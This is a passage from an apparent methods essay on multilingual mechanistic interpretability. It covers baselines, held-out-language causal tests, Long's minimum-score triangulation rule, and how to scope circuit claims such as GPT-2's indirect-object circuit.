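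The formula doesn't apply to a sample chosen for diversity either. Passing in 20 very different languages is arguably better evidence than passing in 20 random ones, but no simple calculation turns it into a percentage. A researcher who wants both kinds of evidence can draw one group of languages at random and a smaller group with MaxSum, and report the results separately.

### Baselines and held-out languages

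Researchers can build the within-language baseline into the score. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) does this for AI agents, which often use different tools when they repeat a task in the same language. The paper divides the agreement between languages by the agreement between two runs in the same language. If two English runs agree 60% of the time, and an English and a Turkish run agree 45% of the time, the agents retain 75% of their usual consistency across the two languages.

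The same ratio works for circuits. An overlap of 0.38 between languages, for example, would be 66% of Rai and colleagues' within-English figure of 0.58. The ratio still ignores components that matter for almost any task, which an unrelated task can reveal. A natural way to use both comparisons, though apparently nobody has proposed it in this form, is

$$\text{relative sharing} = \frac{\text{between languages} - \text{unrelated task}}{\text{within one language} - \text{unrelated task}}$$

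Zhang and colleagues report correlations for indirect objects of 0.72 between languages and 0.48 between unrelated tasks. Calculating relative sharing also requires the baseline correlation within English, which they don't report. If it were 0.75, relative sharing would be 0.89, and the circuits would be nearly identical. If it were 0.90, relative sharing would be only 0.57, and the circuits would be partly shared.

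The baseline has to use the same measure as the claim. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), English agreement prompts with common and rare words gave circuits with different connections, yet the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. Similarly, finding a feature active in several languages doesn't establish that it has the same causal effect in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that were consistently active when Gemma 2 translated. It found between 42 and 83 such features in each of four combinations of languages, but only 22 in all four. It treated those 22 as candidates and went on to test whether a feature that starts translation keeps its causal effect when the languages change.

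The most convincing check is causal transfer to languages that played no part in developing the explanation. The researcher chooses the circuit, direction, layer and threshold using a few languages, then keeps them fixed when testing the others. Choosing the best layer again for each new language would make success much easier. The researcher should also write down where they expect the intervention to work less well. Boguraev and colleagues found weaker transfer between less similar languages, so predicting that the effect halves in Korean is more informative than predicting only that it exists there.

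The results then have to separate three kinds of variation. In place of a single average, the researcher can fit

$$y_{\ell p m} = \mu + a_\ell + b_{\ell p} + c_m + d_{\ell m} + e_{\ell p m}$$

where $y$ is the effect of the intervention in language $\ell$, with wording $p$, in model $m$. The terms $a$, $b$ and $c$ capture how much languages, wordings and models differ, and $d$ captures languages that behave unusually in one particular model. This extends the earlier variance formula to a study that varies all three at once. Even one model can vary during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed agreement in Pythia and found that the head doing most to carry the subject's number changed along the way. A claim that names a head may therefore need to name the training step too.

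### Long's triangulation rule

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes a formal test for accepting or rejecting a circuit. The main example is translation into French, where a model has to choose a masculine, feminine or inclusive form (such as "iel"). The score $M$ is the log-odds of an inclusive form against the more likely of the other two. A reference family is a set of prompts that share the relevant meaning and differ in everything else, such as English, German and Spanish versions of the same source sentence. Changing "he" to "she" changes the meaning, so it creates a new family.

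Researchers then intervene on the circuit in four ways:

| Test | Intervention | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit | $M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{after}} \ge \tau_N$ |
| Sufficiency | Patch in its values from a sentence with a different meaning | $s\,(M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) \ge \tau_S$ |
| Stability | Patch in its values from the same meaning in another language | $\lvert M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}\rvert \le \epsilon$ |
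| Cue control | Patch components that only track the language or script | $\lvert M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}\rvert \le \epsilon$ |

The sign $s$ is +1 or −1, depending on which way the new meaning should push the score. Stability and the cue control together make up the requirement of invariance. Researchers fix the thresholds $\tau_N$, $\tau_S$ and $\epsilon$ in advance. They sample many interventions and calculate $T(e)$, the share that pass when the prompt being changed is in language $e$. They accept the circuit only if

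$$\min_e T(e) \ge \eta$$

Long's rule uses the minimum score across languages, so high scores in some languages can't make up for a low score in another. If a circuit scored 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 in four languages and 0.41 in Turkish, its average would be 0.83. A rule that used the average would accept the circuit at $\eta = 0.8$, but Long's rule would reject it.

To choose $\eta$, researchers run the test on placebo circuits, such as random sets of components or components chosen because they track irrelevant features. They set $\eta$ so that only a small share of placebos, perhaps 5%, pass.

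Calibration may not be enough, because $T$ mixes the four tests. A set of components with no effect on the answer would fail the necessity and sufficiency tests, but it would pass every stability test and could pass every cue control. If each test made up a quarter of the interventions, this set would score about 0.5. Calibrating on random placebos would then set $\eta$ only somewhat above 0.5, so a circuit that failed every sufficiency test but passed the others could still be accepted with a score of 0.75. Requiring a minimum score for each test as well as for each language would fix this.

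Long allows each language to have its own circuit, with a learned map that translates activations from one language's circuit into the coordinates of another's. This is sensible if models use shared and language-specific parts together, but a pass then supports only the weaker claim that the model uses the same algorithm across languages, not that it uses the same heads. A flexible map could also perform part of the computation itself, so Long limits how far the map may distort the activations and requires researchers to test it on new data.

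The paper goes too far when it treats a language-specific circuit as spurious. A mechanism that assembles Turkish suffixes is real even though English prompts never activate it. Failing the test shows only that the circuit isn't general across the tested languages.

Long planned to run experiments with Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Mistral 3 and a dedicated translation model, but the paper reports no results, and none seem to have appeared since. *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, apparently an earlier version, instead defined invariance as having the same relation between the circuit's internal state and the score across variants. Interventions are a stricter test, because a circuit's state can correlate with the answer in every language even if the circuit doesn't help produce it.

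### Matching the wording to the evidence

Shruti Joshi and colleagues argue in *Position* that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because the claims go beyond what the evidence can support. They use the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: what goes together, what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in one particular case. Patching one of GPT-2's Name Mover heads (layer 9, head 6) can show that the head affects the answer on the tested prompts, but not that the result holds for all similar prompts or that this head is the only mechanism, since another route might do the same job.

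Joshi and colleagues had language models compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported in 47–54% of cases, depending on how strictly they counted conventional phrases such as "the circuit". This figure is rough because the models' ratings of wording strength agreed only moderately. It also measures causal strength rather than coverage of languages, but the two problems are related, since a claim like "the model encodes number in head 7" leaves out both the intervention and the prompts.

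Causal inference also offers a way to extend a finding without testing every case. Transportability is the study of when a causal effect measured in one population should hold in another, given how they differ. For instance, a researcher might argue that two languages differ only in how the early layers assemble words, and that the circuit reads the output of those layers. Others can test this assumption, which makes it more useful than a general hope that languages are similar.

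In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out a sequence of questions based on the history of neuroscience. Researchers should ask whether the model uses the information they found, what role a component plays, how the roles fit together, and what stays the same under new conditions. They should also treat their choice of what to study, whether a neuron, head or feature, as a hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, briefly silencing part of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same part. An intervention therefore measures both what the part does and how the rest of the system reacts.

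If different attention heads matter in English and Turkish, Hu and colleagues would look for something more abstract that stays the same, such as the algorithm. This is often reasonable, since other studies have found algorithms that stay the same while the components that carry them out change during training. But a vague enough description will hold in any two languages, as "the model selects the right name" does wherever the model succeeds. Researchers should therefore choose the level of description before testing, or confirm a more abstract claim on languages they haven't used yet.

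Small changes in wording may not be enough to warn readers that a finding is limited. In an experiment with health news, people judged "Exercise helps teens" to be slightly more general than "Exercise helps some teens", but no more general than "Exercise helped teens". Describing a circuit in the past tense therefore probably does little to stop readers from overgeneralizing, but naming the language and the model makes the limit explicit.

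Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* has a good format for stating a finding's scope. Its sample verdict on induction heads ends with a scope line that limits the claim to the GPT-2 family and to sequences that contain repetitions. In the verdict, "triangulated" means that several methods agree on the finding, which is unrelated to Long's use of the word. The highest grade also requires researchers to show that the mechanism fails just outside the stated scope.

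### The indirect object claim, rewritten and widened

People often summarise the best-known circuit as showing how language models identify indirect objects. Wang and colleagues themselves limited it to GPT-2 small. With its full scope, the claim would read roughly like this:

> In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads account for most of the model's average preference for the recipient's name over the giver's. The evidence comes from English sentences built from 15 similar templates, with first names that are single tokens. When researchers replace the outputs of all the other heads with their averages for the same template, 87% of the preference remains. We expect the result to hold for other single-token first names in these templates. We have not tested other languages or independently trained models, and the account is incomplete for sentences in which both names occur twice.

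A wider claim might be that multilingual models detect which name occurred twice and use its position to favor the other name as the answer. This claim is about the algorithm, so it can be true even if different models use different attention heads. The table applies the whole procedure to this claim. "Synthesis" marks steps that no single source cited here proposes in this form.

| Step | Origin | In this study |
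|---|---|---|
| Define the target population | Simons and colleagues | Multilingual models with 1–10 billion parameters, in languages where they usually pick the right name |
| Name every language and variety | Bender rule | Including English, and which English |
| Choose languages by structure | Ploeger and colleagues, with a random group added | 20 drawn at random from the frame, 5 more by MaxSum |
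| Account for lost languages | Synthesis | Numbers lost at each filter, for each model |
| Add a baseline and a control | Synthesis | Two sets of English wordings, and verb agreement as the unrelated task |
| Test transfer to held-out languages | Synthesis | Develop the test in English and three others, then freeze it |
| Require a minimum in every language | Long | Thresholds set with random groups of heads |
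| Separate the sources of variation | Synthesis | Eight wordings per language, four model families |
| Match the claim to the test | *Position* and Hu and colleagues | Claim the algorithm, and name heads only where tested |

The prompts need the most care, because the original templates don't suit verb-final languages. A pattern like "Mary and John went to the store. The person John gave a drink to was" works in English, Japanese and Turkish. The English prompts should also include this pattern, because otherwise a difference between English and Japanese could come from the pattern alone. Native speakers should write the prompts with local names, and the score should cover the whole name so that names with several tokens don't have to be excluded.

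For the causal test, the researcher would use English prompts to find a direction that encodes whether the first or the second name is repeated, then switch the value along that direction while the model processes a Turkish prompt. If the model uses the same signal in Turkish, it should now answer with the wrong name. As a control, the researcher would make an equally large shift along a random direction, which should rarely change the answer.

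If the finding held in all 20 randomly sampled languages in a model, it could still fail in up to 14% of the languages in the sampling frame. If it failed in one of the 20, the limit would be 22%. If the behavioural filter removed six languages and the finding held in the other 14, the limit would be 19% and would apply only to languages in which that model can do the task.

### Cost, weak models, translation and missing tasks

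Testing an existing explanation in 20 languages takes far fewer runs than tracing a circuit from scratch in each one. With 400 prompts per language and a model with 200 heads, patching every head once per prompt takes 1.6 million runs, which would be expensive. Testing the explanation with four interventions per prompt takes 32,000, and the researcher only has to trace new circuits where the explanation fails. Good prompts in 20 languages may cost more than the computing. A researcher who can't afford them can still publish the narrow claim, which is often all an experiment needs, as Mook argued for psychology.

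The objection that models are weak in many languages is harder to answer. On the Bible verses, the three models averaged 10–14% across all 1,506 languages, while random guessing among six topics would give about 17%. A representative sample of the world's languages would therefore have left almost no behaviour to trace. Newer models handle more languages, but the problem remains for most small languages. Researchers can try several wordings or add worked examples before they exclude a language. They can also examine the wrong answers, as Lu and colleagues did for facts. If the model still can't do the task, the finding is untested in that language, and the claim should cover only languages the model can handle.

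Imperfect translations can make a shared circuit look different. Long recommends checking that each version keeps the relevant meaning, by rule or with human annotators where possible, because a language model used as judge may share the errors of the model under study. Long would also insert deliberate mistakes, such as a changed name, to see whether the test detects them. Some stilted English prompts would help too. If they weaken the effect as much as Turkish does, the language probably isn't the cause. Rewriting the prompts only for languages that failed will bias the result towards generality, so researchers should decide beforehand to use a second set of prompts in every language.

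Some tasks don't exist in every language. Finnish uses "hän" for both "he" and "she", so it can't support or refute a claim about how models choose a pronoun's gender. That claim applies only to languages whose pronouns mark gender, so the sample should come from those. Replacing verb agreement with a loosely similar task, such as matching Chinese nouns with their classifiers, tests a different claim. Researchers need to decide which languages have the task before they see any results, because they may be tempted to exclude a language where the circuit failed by deciding afterwards that it lacks the task.
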